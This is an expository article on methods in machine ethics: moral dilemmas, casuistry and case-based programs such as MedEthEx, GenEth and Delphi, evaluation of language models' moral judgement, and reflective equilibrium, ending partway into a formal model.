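# Debate and Moral Dilemmas as Methods for Machine Ethics

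## What are debate and moral dilemmas used for in machine ethics?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral judgement into artificial systems and how to test it. Researchers often use moral dilemmas, which are situations where moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. Some also use structured debate, in which people or machines argue for opposing answers to a dilemma.

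Suppose Ruth promises her friend Paul to keep a secret, and he tells her that he plans to leave the bakery he runs with Helen. A week later, Helen tells Ruth that she is about to sign a five-year lease on a second shop, which she expects Paul to manage. Ruth can't warn Helen without breaking her promise to Paul, but if she says nothing, Helen may sign a lease that ruins her.

Researchers could do four things with this case. First, they could decide it by comparing it with earlier cases. Almost everyone would keep a promise of silence about a surprise party, and almost everyone would break it if Paul's secret were that he blacks out at the wheel and still drives other people's children to school. Ruth's problem lies somewhere between, so researchers would have to say which settled case it resembles more, and in what respects. Philosophers call this method casuistry, and computer scientists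 call it case-based reasoning. Second, researchers could stage a debate, with one speaker for silence, another for the warning and a judge to pick the winner, or let a group discuss the case without a judge. Third, they could train a model on the story by pairing it with an answer that people have endorsed and adjusting the model until it gives answers of that kind. Fourth, they could test a finished system by giving it the story, recording whether it chooses silence or the warning, and checking whether its verdict changes when Ruth and Paul swap names.

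Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, say the field aims to make machines behave acceptably toward their human users, and perhaps toward other machines. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) explains why this is difficult for engineers. They build well to a clear specification, such as a chess program that wins games or a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans floors with little supervision, but moral behaviour has no clear specification because people disagree about it. For example, it is unclear whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to help a stranger if that delays its owner's tasks. Allen, Wallach and Smit also disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind. They thought that question could wait, because people can work on getting machines to act as if they were moral agents without deciding whether they are.

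### Hard choices and insoluble ones

Philosophers use "dilemma" more narrowly than everyday speech, which applies the word to any hard choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the agent in a dilemma ought to do each of two acts and can do either, but cannot do both. A dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. Plato gives an example that doesn't meet this last condition, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind and now wants it back. Returning what one owes matters, but protecting people from harm plainly matters more here, and the man can return the weapon later. The version of Ruth's case with the blackouts is of the same sort.

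Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student in occupied France is harder to dismiss. The student was torn between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. Some philosophers attribute the difficulty to uncertainty about consequences, and think he ought to go if he knew that he would make a difference to the war. Others think the two obligations are equally strong, whatever the facts. An onlooker cannot tell which explanation is right just by feeling stuck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that not knowing which obligation prevails does not show that neither does. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) likewise distinguishes genuine dilemmas from cases in which a person does not, and perhaps cannot, know the right thing to do.

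Philosophers still disagree about whether any dilemma is truly insoluble. The best-known argument that none is can be stated using Ruth's case. A stands for keeping the promise, B for warning Helen, O for "Ruth ought to" and C for "Ruth can".

1. O(A)
2. O(B)
3. Not C(A and B)
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B)
5. If O(A and B), then C(A and B)

Lines 1, 2 and 4 give O(A and B). Adding line 5 gives C(A and B), which contradicts line 3. Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas therefore has to give up either line 4, the principle that separate duties add up to a joint duty, or line 5, the principle that "ought" implies "can". Philosophers have tried both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different argument as harder to escape. If Ruth ought to warn Helen, and warning Helen means breaking the promise, then it seems Ruth ought to break the promise. But by assumption she also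 ought to keep it, so breaking it is both obligatory and forbidden.

*Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) sets out an opposing argument based on guilt. Guilt is appropriate only for someone who ought to have acted otherwise. In some hard cases guilt seems appropriate whichever way the person chose, so she ought to have acted otherwise whichever way she chose. An opponent can reply that the fitting emotion is regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, is harder for the opponent to answer. The mother has the same duty to each child, so ranking duties by importance does not help. The usual answer is that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, much as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving either.

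Machine ethics doesn't need to settle this, and most dilemmas in the field are dilemmas in the loose sense. But anyone who scores answers should care whether a dilemma can be solved. If a few facts would decide Ruth's case, such as whether Helen can get out of the lease or whether Paul has really made up his mind, then a system that asks for them does better than one that picks a side. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists the neglect of this skill, recognizing when more information is needed, as one of three shortcomings of earlier tests. If the case is insoluble, marking one answer as correct is a mistake.

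### Starting from principles or from cases

A programmer who wants a machine to handle Ruth's case can use a top-down or a bottom-up method. These standard labels go back to *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). Top-down methods start from principles and work out what they imply for the case. Bottom-up methods start from cases that people have already judged, and the machine extracts a pattern from them.

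The principles are usually utilitarian or deontological. A utilitarian judges an act by its total consequences, and a deontologist judges it by duties and prohibitions. The two theories often agree. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a woman who helps an old man being harassed by teenagers on the subway. A utilitarian approves because she spares him more pain than the teenagers lose in amusement, and a deontologist approves because there is a duty to help people in distress. The theories conflict in the case of John, who wants to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but accidentally tells her the truth because he is misinformed. His act has a good result, but a follower of Kant will still call it wrong.

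Utilitarianism looks easy to program. Anderson and Anderson describe the calculation for its simplest form, which counts only pleasure and displeasure:

total = sum over everyone affected of (intensity × duration × probability)

The machine computes this for each possible act and picks the act with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's silence gives Helen a 50% chance of a year's misery at intensity −2, for a total of −2 × 365 × 0.5 = −365. A warning is certain to make Paul angry for 90 days at intensity −1, for a total of −90, so the machine picks the warning. If the chance of Helen's misery falls to 10%, the total for silence becomes −73 and the machine picks silence. The arithmetic is trivial, but the result depends on intensities, durations and probabilities that nobody knows.

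A deontological program has a different problem, which is that its rules can conflict. "Keep your promises" and "warn people of serious harm" are both sensible rules, and Ruth cannot obey both. The programmer can rank them, but a fixed ranking gives silly results when the harm is minor and the promise is important. Adding exceptions one by one makes the rule very long.

Bottom-up methods don't require anyone to state the rule, but they need many cases with consistent labels, and the machine may learn the wrong pattern or fail on cases unlike those it was trained on. In a hybrid approach, Anderson and Anderson had a machine derive a principle from examples of correct judgements in a limited domain and then use that principle to guide its behaviour. Philosophers who revise principles and judgements about cases until they fit together call the result reflective equilibrium.

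Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 such machines in the literature up to 2020. Most were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. Tolmeijer and colleagues counted case-based reasoning as top-down because people supply the knowledge and the programmer only translates it. Under the distinction drawn above, between principles and judged cases, case-based reasoning is bottom-up.

### Guiding a system and evaluating it

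Most of the recent work concerns language models. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is, and it produces answers by adding one word at a time. Developers set its internal numbers by training it on an enormous amount of writing. At that stage nobody has given it a moral rule, so its answer about Ruth reflects what people have written about promises, business partners and friends.

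Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as dilemmas with endorsed answers, to make similar answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody has to write out the ideal answer, but the model may learn to sound confident rather than to judge well if that is what the scorer rewards.

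All of this counts as guiding, which means changing or steering what a system does. Giving the system settled cases to consult, or having it debate a question before it answers, is also guiding. Evaluating means assessing how good the system's moral judgement is, whether or not anyone then tries to improve it. Ruth's case could serve either purpose, but hardly both for the same model, because a model that has trained on the story and its answer may get it right only by having memorised the answer.

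For a long time researchers put more effort into guiding machines' behavior than into evaluating it. Over half of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios with reasonable-looking results. Allen and colleagues had already called for proper tests in 2006, and discussed one candidate, a moral version of the Turing test. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, with all identifying details removed. If the judge can pick out the machine more often than chance, the machine fails. Allen and colleagues acknowledged that behaving indistinguishably from a human may be too low a standard.

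### Reliability, validity and the missing answer key

Suppose a bathroom scale shows 75 kilograms every time a man who weighs 68 steps on it. The scale is reliable, because it gives the same reading when nothing relevant has changed, but it is not valid, because the reading is not his weight.

Any method that produces or tests moral verdicts can be judged on its reliability and validity. It is reliable to the degree that its verdicts stay the same when nothing morally relevant changes, even if details such as the names in the story or the order of the options do. It is valid to the degree that it measures or improves moral judgement itself, rather than something that accompanies it, such as fluent prose. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 language models on 23 moral topics across 64 countries. It drew five answers from each model for every pairing of country and topic, and measured the model's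 self-consistency as the average similarity of the five judgements. This is a reasonable measure of one kind of reliability, but it does not measure validity, because a model that gave the same bad judgement five times would get a perfect score.

Reliability is easier to check than validity because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. One can check a scale's validity by putting a known weight on it, but it is unclear what the equivalent of a known weight would be in ethics. A photograph either shows a giraffe or it does not, as Tolmeijer and colleagues observe, but whether objective moral facts exist is controversial, and even those who believe in them admit that they are harder to identify than an animal in a photograph.

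Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three possible standards for correct answers. The first is the opinion of ordinary people, which varies between cultures and can split a country's population almost evenly on questions like abortion. Even near-unanimous opinion can be wrong, as broad agreement on slavery once was. The second is the opinion of moral philosophers, who are deeply divided on fundamental questions and whose claim to expertise is open to challenge. The third is the law, which does not cover most of daily life. Ruth, for example, breaks no law by staying silent, and in most contexts lying would be legal too.

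Many tests use people's opinions as the answer key. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning, makes the related point that reproducing what people value differs from applying moral norms correctly in a particular situation.

Several methods try to do without an answer key, but none succeeds. Kilov and colleagues score the reasoning by whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case and weighs them sensibly. This seems to me to be progress for Ruth's case, where two thoughtful people might reach opposite verdicts through equally good reasoning.

 

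But someone still has to define sensible weighing. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that methods of this kind rely on a human standard that does not carry over to a world of plural values. It proposes checking whether a model's judgements meet structural conditions, without using a human baseline, though well-ordered judgements can still be wrong. Other researchers let language models grade each other, which *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares to students marking each other's homework. Showing that debate leads a judge to the right answer also requires questions with known answers, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) argues that this undercuts the use of debate in contested domains.

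Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against exaggerating this difficulty, because laypeople and experts largely agree on what decent behaviour is in many areas of ordinary life, and a machine with a narrow job may never face a trolley dilemma. Where people agree, their shared judgment can serve roughly as a standard for marking a machine's answers. For example, hardly anyone would dispute that a system should fail if it told Ruth to keep quiet about the blackouts.

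It is less clear what one can infer from a pass. Researchers distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally relevant reasons. Competence matters because no test covers every case a system will meet. In a *Nature* paper described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), Haas and colleagues hold that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. With people, a run of good answers is decent evidence of the ability behind them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers that inference unsafe for language models, because their successful answers do not establish the understanding that would normally lie behind a moral judgement. A model might answer the blackouts case well because its training text is full of similar stories, but have nothing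 comparable to draw on when Helen is about to sign her lease.

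## Can a machine decide new moral cases by comparing them with settled ones?

Judges, doctors and priests often approach a hard case by looking for similar but easier ones, and casuists do the same in ethics. Casuists call the settled cases paradigm cases. When they compare a new case with a paradigm case, they look only for morally relevant differences, meaning those that could justify a different verdict.

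The medical ethicist Carson Strong turned the method into a procedure in 1988. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, give it in five steps, which Ruth could follow like this:

1. Identify the principles and duties that bear on the case. Ruth should keep her promises and protect her friends from harm.
2. Identify the options. She can stay silent, warn Helen, or press Paul to tell Helen himself.
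3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ. Secrets differ in how much harm they do, and to whom.
4. For each option, find a real or invented paradigm case that would justify it. The surprise party justifies silence, and the blackouts justify a warning.
5. Decide which paradigm is closest to the case on the factors from step 3.

According to *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), theologians and lawyers called this approach "casuistry" from the 14th to the 17th century, and later scholars rejected it because it is open to manipulation. The most famous attack came from Blaise Pascal, whose *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657 mocked the Jesuits for excusing almost anything. The Church forbade duelling, for example, but one casuist Pascal quoted thought that a gentleman could accept a challenge in good conscience if he walked to the appointed field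 as if taking a stroll and defended himself when attacked. Strolling and self-defence are both innocent, but comparing the duel to them leaves out the fact that the man knew about the appointment.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s and noticed that its members usually agreed about particular cases even when they disagreed about the principles behind their verdicts. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that cases were a more reliable starting point than principles, and that Pascal had exposed bad casuistry rather than a fault in the method. Medical ethicists took up the method again, and programmers soon did too.

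### Comparing stories about telling the truth

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built Truth-Teller to make the kind of comparison that Strong's last step requires. It compares two cases about whether to tell the truth, but does not choose the paradigm or give a verdict. A person enters each case as a diagram of the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The program has a catalogue of about 80 relationships and files every reason under fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

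In one pair of cases, Victor, a young lawyer, wonders whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. In the other case, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. Truth-Teller compares the two cases in four phases.

*Alignment* pairs up similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and in Terry's case the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules, so the program matches these reasons under fairness. Terry also has a reason to set children an example of honesty, which has no counterpart in Victor's case.

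*Qualification* marks how strong each reason is. One reason counts as stronger than another if more is at stake, or if it does better on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and no worse on the others. Clients place more trust in a lawyer than opposing teams place in a coach, so fairness weighs more heavily for Victor.

*Marshalling* selects the points worth making, and *interpretation* turns them into English. The finished text gives one argument that Victor has the stronger case for honesty, based on his client's trust, and another that Terry does, based partly on the children and his unselfish motives.

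The program's selection depends on which two dilemmas it compares. When McLaren and Ashley replaced Terry's dilemma with Josh's, in which a murderer asks Josh for the address of his next victim, the program put the threat to life first and classed the two dilemmas as hard to compare.

Five ethicists graded the program's comparisons of 20 randomly chosen pairs from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. They also graded two comparisons written by people, without knowing which these were. The program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, compared with 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8 for the human texts. Two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. These results are encouraging for a program from 1995, but two human texts are a very small sample, and they dealt with different pairs of cases.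 Strong, whose procedure had inspired the work, took part in the evaluation.

The ethicists' complaints about the program are more informative than the marks they gave it. Several wanted it to ask "what if" questions. They also doubted the matches it made using abstract categories. For example, it treated Victor's wish for professional status and his wish for money as the same kind of reason because both produce a benefit. A person had decided in advance that "producing benefit" was a useful category, and the ethicists were not sure it was.

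McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, searches for precedents itself. It works in engineering ethics, where a code might tell engineers to protect the public without saying whether a hairline crack in a stairwell counts as a danger. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) says that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles precisely enough to deduce verdicts from them. But experts who explain a decision often link a principle to particular facts, and enough of these links show what the principle means in practice. SIROCCO uses the links to predict which stored principles and cases are relevant to a new dilemma. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe this as closer to pure casuistry than other programs of its time, and note that SIROCCO makes no judgement of its own, which leaves the decision to the engineer.

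### A patient who refuses treatment

MedEthEx does give verdicts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which people should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. MedEthEx instead uses a rule learned from cases on which ethicists agree.

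The program handles one dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a doctor or nurse has recommended. Should the professional accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind? Three duties bear on the choice, and an expert scores how far each action satisfies or violates them:

- Nonmaleficence, the duty to avoid harm, runs from −2 (the action will probably lead to severe harm that was preventable) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm).
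- Beneficence, the duty to do good, runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, according to the patient's quality of life.
- Respect for autonomy takes only three values. Trying again scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the professional believes that the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 otherwise.

A fully autonomous decision is based on a sufficient understanding of the situation. It is also sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of inner constraints, such as pain, irrational fears or values that will probably change.

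The program learned from four cases. Each triple in the table gives the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | (−2, −2, +2) | (+2, +2, −1) | Accept |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | (0, −1, +1) | (0, +1, −1) | Accept |
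| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | (−1, −1, +1) | (+1, +1, −1) | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because depression has resigned him to being an outcast | (0, −2, +1) | (0, +2, −1) | Try again |

MedEthEx works with differences between the two actions. For the antibiotic, accepting minus trying again gives

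(−2 − 2, −2 − 2, 2 − (−1)) = (−4, −4, +3)

This is a positive example, because the right action comes first. Swapping the actions gives a negative example, (+4, +4, −3). The program then applies inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. It searches for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Let N, B and A be the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. MedEthEx learned to prefer the first action if at least one of these rules holds:

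1. A ≥ 3
2. N ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
3. N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
4. B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

The religious patient's case satisfies rule 1, so the doctor should accept his refusal even though he will probably die. With the actions swapped, A is −3 and the case satisfies none of the rules.

Now suppose another patient with the same infection refuses the same antibiotic because he wrongly believes it contains poison. Only one score changes: accepting his refusal now gets +1 for autonomy instead of +2. Subtracting the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again gives (+4, +4, −2), which satisfies rule 3, so the doctor should try again. This case was not among the four the program learned from.

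With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has 18 possible cases. In nine of them the decision is fully autonomous, and rule 1 tells the doctor to accept it. The other nine come out like this:

| Harm from refusing | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some | Try again | Try again | Try again |
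| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a patient's decision that is not fully autonomous if it leads to any preventable harm or deprives the patient of a large benefit. The rule is sensible, and Anderson and colleagues consider it philosophically interesting.

Giving each duty a weight and adding up the weighted scores fails to reproduce the verdicts in both the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases. Let n, b and a be the weights of the three duties. In the chemotherapy case, the differences in favour of trying again are (+2, +2, −2), so the verdict requires n + b > a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(n + b). Together they give 3a > 4a, which is impossible unless autonomy has a negative weight. However, the result depends partly on the scoring. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored +10 instead of +2, suitable weights would reproduce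 all 18 verdicts.

The right answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the intuitions of the project's own ethicist, so a rule that matches them shows only that the program captured these people's views. The program also leaves the doctor to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous. A doctor who regards a religious ban on medicine as an irrational fear will enter +1 and get the opposite verdict, with a man's life at stake. MedEthEx applies the rule correctly either way, but the moral disagreement is over which number to enter.

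### Learning which features matter

GenEth, the successor to MedEthEx, derives its duties from cases rather than starting with a fixed list. An ethicist supplies the cases, names the ethically relevant features of each and states which action is right. The program infers whether there is a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the method with a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the car should not take control. The right action differs from the wrong one by (0, 0, 2) on preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. GenEth starts with a rule that covers every case, then raises the rule's thresholds until the rule no longer covers the case with the two actions swapped, (0, 0, −2). The resulting rule is "autonomy ≥ −1".

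In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of his lane on an empty road, and the car should take over. The differences are (0, 2, −2). The existing rule does not cover this case and wrongly covers its swapped version, so GenEth narrows it to "lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1" and adds an alternative, "lane ≥ 1". A third driver is speeding to a hospital, so the ethicist adds two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. After six cases, the rules amount to staying in lane, avoiding collisions and harm, and preventing speeding unless it may save a life.

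GenEth can also detect contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, then either the ethicist has missed a feature that only one of the cases has, or the scale is too coarse. GenEth thus signals when the ethicist needs to look for a morally relevant difference between cases, as a casuist would.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules in four domains by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions each. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Disagreement was greatest in the domain about patients who refuse treatment.

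Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features would improve the results. They are probably right, but the rewording would also make the test less useful, because someone who has been told what matters only has to weigh it. In real life, Ruth first has to notice that Helen is about to sign a lease.

They also think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they recommend keeping a human involved in those cases. This makes the method safer and more modest. The method suits a robot that reminds people to take their pills, since most of the cases it meets will have agreed answers, but it offers little help with the cases that made casuistry necessary.

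### Delphi and the average opinion

Entering duties by hand works for 18 cases but not for everyday life. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used judgements from a crowd instead of an ethicist. They assembled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, and used them to train Delphi, a language model that takes a short description and returns a verdict. Delphi had to extract the features of each situation from the wording because no one specified them.

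Delphi often handled small changes to a case well. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It classed throwing a ball as fine, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meatball as rude.

Delphi's judgement matched the crowd's on 92.8% of the examples that Jiang and colleagues had held back from training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then one of the best general language models. Delphi had trained on a huge number of other examples from the same collection, so its lead shows that this training works, but not that the crowd is right. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that Delphi was inconsistent and had absorbed social biases.

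Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in a published response that averaging people's opinions is not the same as making a moral judgement. A moral judgement should be based on reasons, and asking more people will not help if most of them have overlooked a relevant one.

Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say about a situation. They present it as the bottom-up half of a project that also needs constraints from above, because justice sometimes requires rejecting widely held beliefs. (Whether principles and judgements about cases can correct each other in this way is the subject of the next section.)

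This meets the objection in theory, but Delphi's outputs don't fit it very well. Delphi returned "It's wrong" rather than "most people would call this wrong", and Jiang and colleagues call the collection a moral textbook. The public sent the online demonstration more than four million queries, and a reader would naturally take the answers as moral advice.

Delphi's verdicts are also harder to challenge than those of the older programs. Anyone who doubts a verdict from GenEth can trace it to a rule, and the rule to the cases behind it. Delphi's training cases are stored only as tiny adjustments to billions of numbers, so nobody can identify the precedent that decided a question and argue that it doesn't apply.

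### Giving precedents to a language model

A case repository keeps the precedents outside the model, where people can read and change them. Feng and colleagues propose four steps for building one, and illustrate the steps with the example of people asking a chatbot for legal advice.

The researchers first collected 33 seed cases, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company sells its users' data and asks what legal strategy to adopt. The researchers then held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who chose among five types of response: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer and a follow-up question. The experts also explained what their choice depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operates, whether minors play its games and whether its advertisers collect data too.

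In the third step, GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one of these dimensions. For example, it produced one version in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect their own data, and one in which they share their data with the company. Finally, members of the public turn the cases into precedents by rating how appropriate and harmful each type of response would be. They also correct cases that make no sense.

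The precedents record how a chatbot should respond, not who is in the right, and people can probably agree on a response more easily. Feng and colleagues also point out that communities with different values could keep different repositories and use them with any model. But they offer a proposal with examples, and the examples don't show that a model with such a repository behaves better than one without it.

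Developers usually give a model stored cases through retrieval. A program converts each stored case into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It does the same with the new case, finds the stored cases whose lists are closest, and adds them and their verdicts to the model's instructions so the model can consult them when it answers. Developers can also train a model on worked cases to argue from them, which raises questions that are better discussed with other training on dilemmas.

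Retrieval takes little computation and needs no hand-coded duties, but similar content is a poor guide to moral similarity. Killing a bear to save a child and killing a bear to please a child differ by one word but get opposite verdicts. Ruth's case shares more vocabulary with a story about two bakers who quarrel over a recipe than with one about a surgeon who hides a tremor from his patients. Yet her position is much closer to that of the surgeon's colleague, who has promised to say nothing. A capable model may detect that a retrieved precedent doesn't fit, but the result then depends on the model's own assessment of relevance rather than the repository's similarity ranking.

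### Which similarities count?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any two things are alike in countless ways, so calling them similar is uninformative until someone specifies how they are similar. For a casuist, choosing which similarities count is a moral decision. Suppose a program compares Ruth's case with the surprise party and the blackouts by counting matches on two features: whether a life is at risk, and whether somebody outside the promise will suffer from not knowing. Ruth's case matches the party on the first feature and the blackouts on the second, so the count is tied.

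A third feature breaks the tie. If the program also checks whether Paul is doing anything illegal, Ruth's case moves closer to the party, because planning a surprise and planning to leave a business are both legal, and she should keep quiet. If it instead checks whether the person who doesn't know the secret would later be glad it was kept, her case moves closer to the blackouts, and she should warn Helen. Both features sound reasonable, and the arithmetic is the same each time, so the verdict depends on which feature someone chose to add.

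The same thing went wrong with Pascal's duellist, and none of the programs prevents it. Even GenEth's contradiction check shows only that the listed features leave out some difference between the cases. If two patients have the same scores and opposite verdicts, adding their surnames as a feature would remove the contradiction just as well as adding their reasons for refusing, so the ethicist has to know that surnames don't matter.

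A casuist can reply that everyone does know which differences between cases matter. People dismiss most differences without a thought, and ethicists who disagree about Kant may still agree that a patient's reasons matter and his surname doesn't. This reply works for most of ordinary life, but it fails when people dispute what is relevant. Two doctors who disagree about whether religious conviction makes a refusal autonomous cannot settle the question by finding the nearest precedent, because they will disagree about which precedent is nearest.

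Language models have changed one part of this problem, since they can pick out features that nobody has entered by hand. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* makes a stronger claim. It argues that early systems were very far from the moral perception that even rudimentary moral skill requires, and that the best current models by all appearances have this perception. Giving a good model Ruth's story shows why this view is attractive.

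The controlled evidence is less favorable, but also older. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues found that six leading models generally did better than ordinary people on standard ethical vignettes, which present the relevant features clearly. When the researchers mixed those features with irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people. Newer models may well have closed the gap, but checking this would require testing them on cases with irrelevant details.

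*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) tested popular open language models on deductive moral reasoning, which applies a given principle to a case, and abductive moral reasoning, which works back from the details of a case to the account that best makes sense of them. Results varied considerably between models, and their shortcomings were greatest in abductive reasoning. The benchmark does not directly test casuistry, because the models had no precedents to consult. But a model has to work out what kind of case it is facing before it can tell which precedents to use, and that task is closer to abduction than to deduction.

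## Can principles and judgements about cases correct each other?

MedEthEx and GenEth took an ethicist's verdicts as given and looked for rules that fitted them. People also use principles to correct their judgements about cases. Suppose Ruth comes to believe that a promise of silence isn't binding when a stranger's safety is at stake, and then remembers that she once kept quiet about a colleague who drove home drunk. She may well conclude from the principle that she was wrong to keep quiet.

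Nelson Goodman described this kind of two-way correction in the 1950s, when he was writing about logic rather than ethics. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) recounts that he wanted to know what justifies the rules of inference. He answered that people change a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics to defend his theory of justice, and named it reflective equilibrium. Philosophers use the name for both the procedure and its result.

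### Judgements, principles and background theories

Rawls's procedure starts only from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Ruth shouldn't rely on what she thought an hour after a quarrel with Paul, or on any view she holds because Helen owes her money. Rawls also excluded hesitant judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives a good reason to doubt this restriction: a man with far-right convictions who faintly feels the appeal of equality would have to discard the one judgement that might improve his views.

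The next step is to look for principles that fit the considered judgements and, when a principle and a judgement conflict, to revise whichever seems weaker. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) takes an example from Rawls. It seems plausible that the majority's will is just, but this principle would let a majority suppress a minority's religion. Most people are surer that this would be wrong than they are of the principle, so they have to revise the principle.

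A procedure that only matches principles to a person's existing judgements, with small corrections, leads to a narrow equilibrium. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred a wide one, which also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. For example, if psychologists find that people judge the same medical choice differently when a doctor describes it in terms of deaths rather than survivors, that is a reason to distrust a judgement made after hearing only one description.

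Daniels added that a background theory needs some support of its own. Suppose Ruth defends promise-keeping with the theory that no friendship survives a broken promise, but she believes the theory only because breaking promises seems so wrong to her. The theory then gives her no further reason to think that breaking promises is wrong.

Nobody can carry out the wide procedure in full, because it would mean considering every plausible principle and every argument about it. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and settled for comparing his theory with a few familiar rivals.

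### A formal model

This description leaves out how much a principle has to explain before it is worth giving up a judgement for. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answer with a model that a computer can run. It begins with a fixed list of sentences and a record of which sentences imply which others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

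- *Account* is how well the theory agrees with the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but the person does not accept.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how far the person has stuck to the commitments she started with. There is a penalty of 1 for each one she has dropped or denied, and none for adding new ones.

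For a list of seven sentences and their negations, the formulas are:

account = 1 − (penalties ÷ 7)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences the theory implies)²

faithfulness = 1 − (penalties ÷ 7)²

The achievement function adds these up, with weights that sum to 1:

achievement = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

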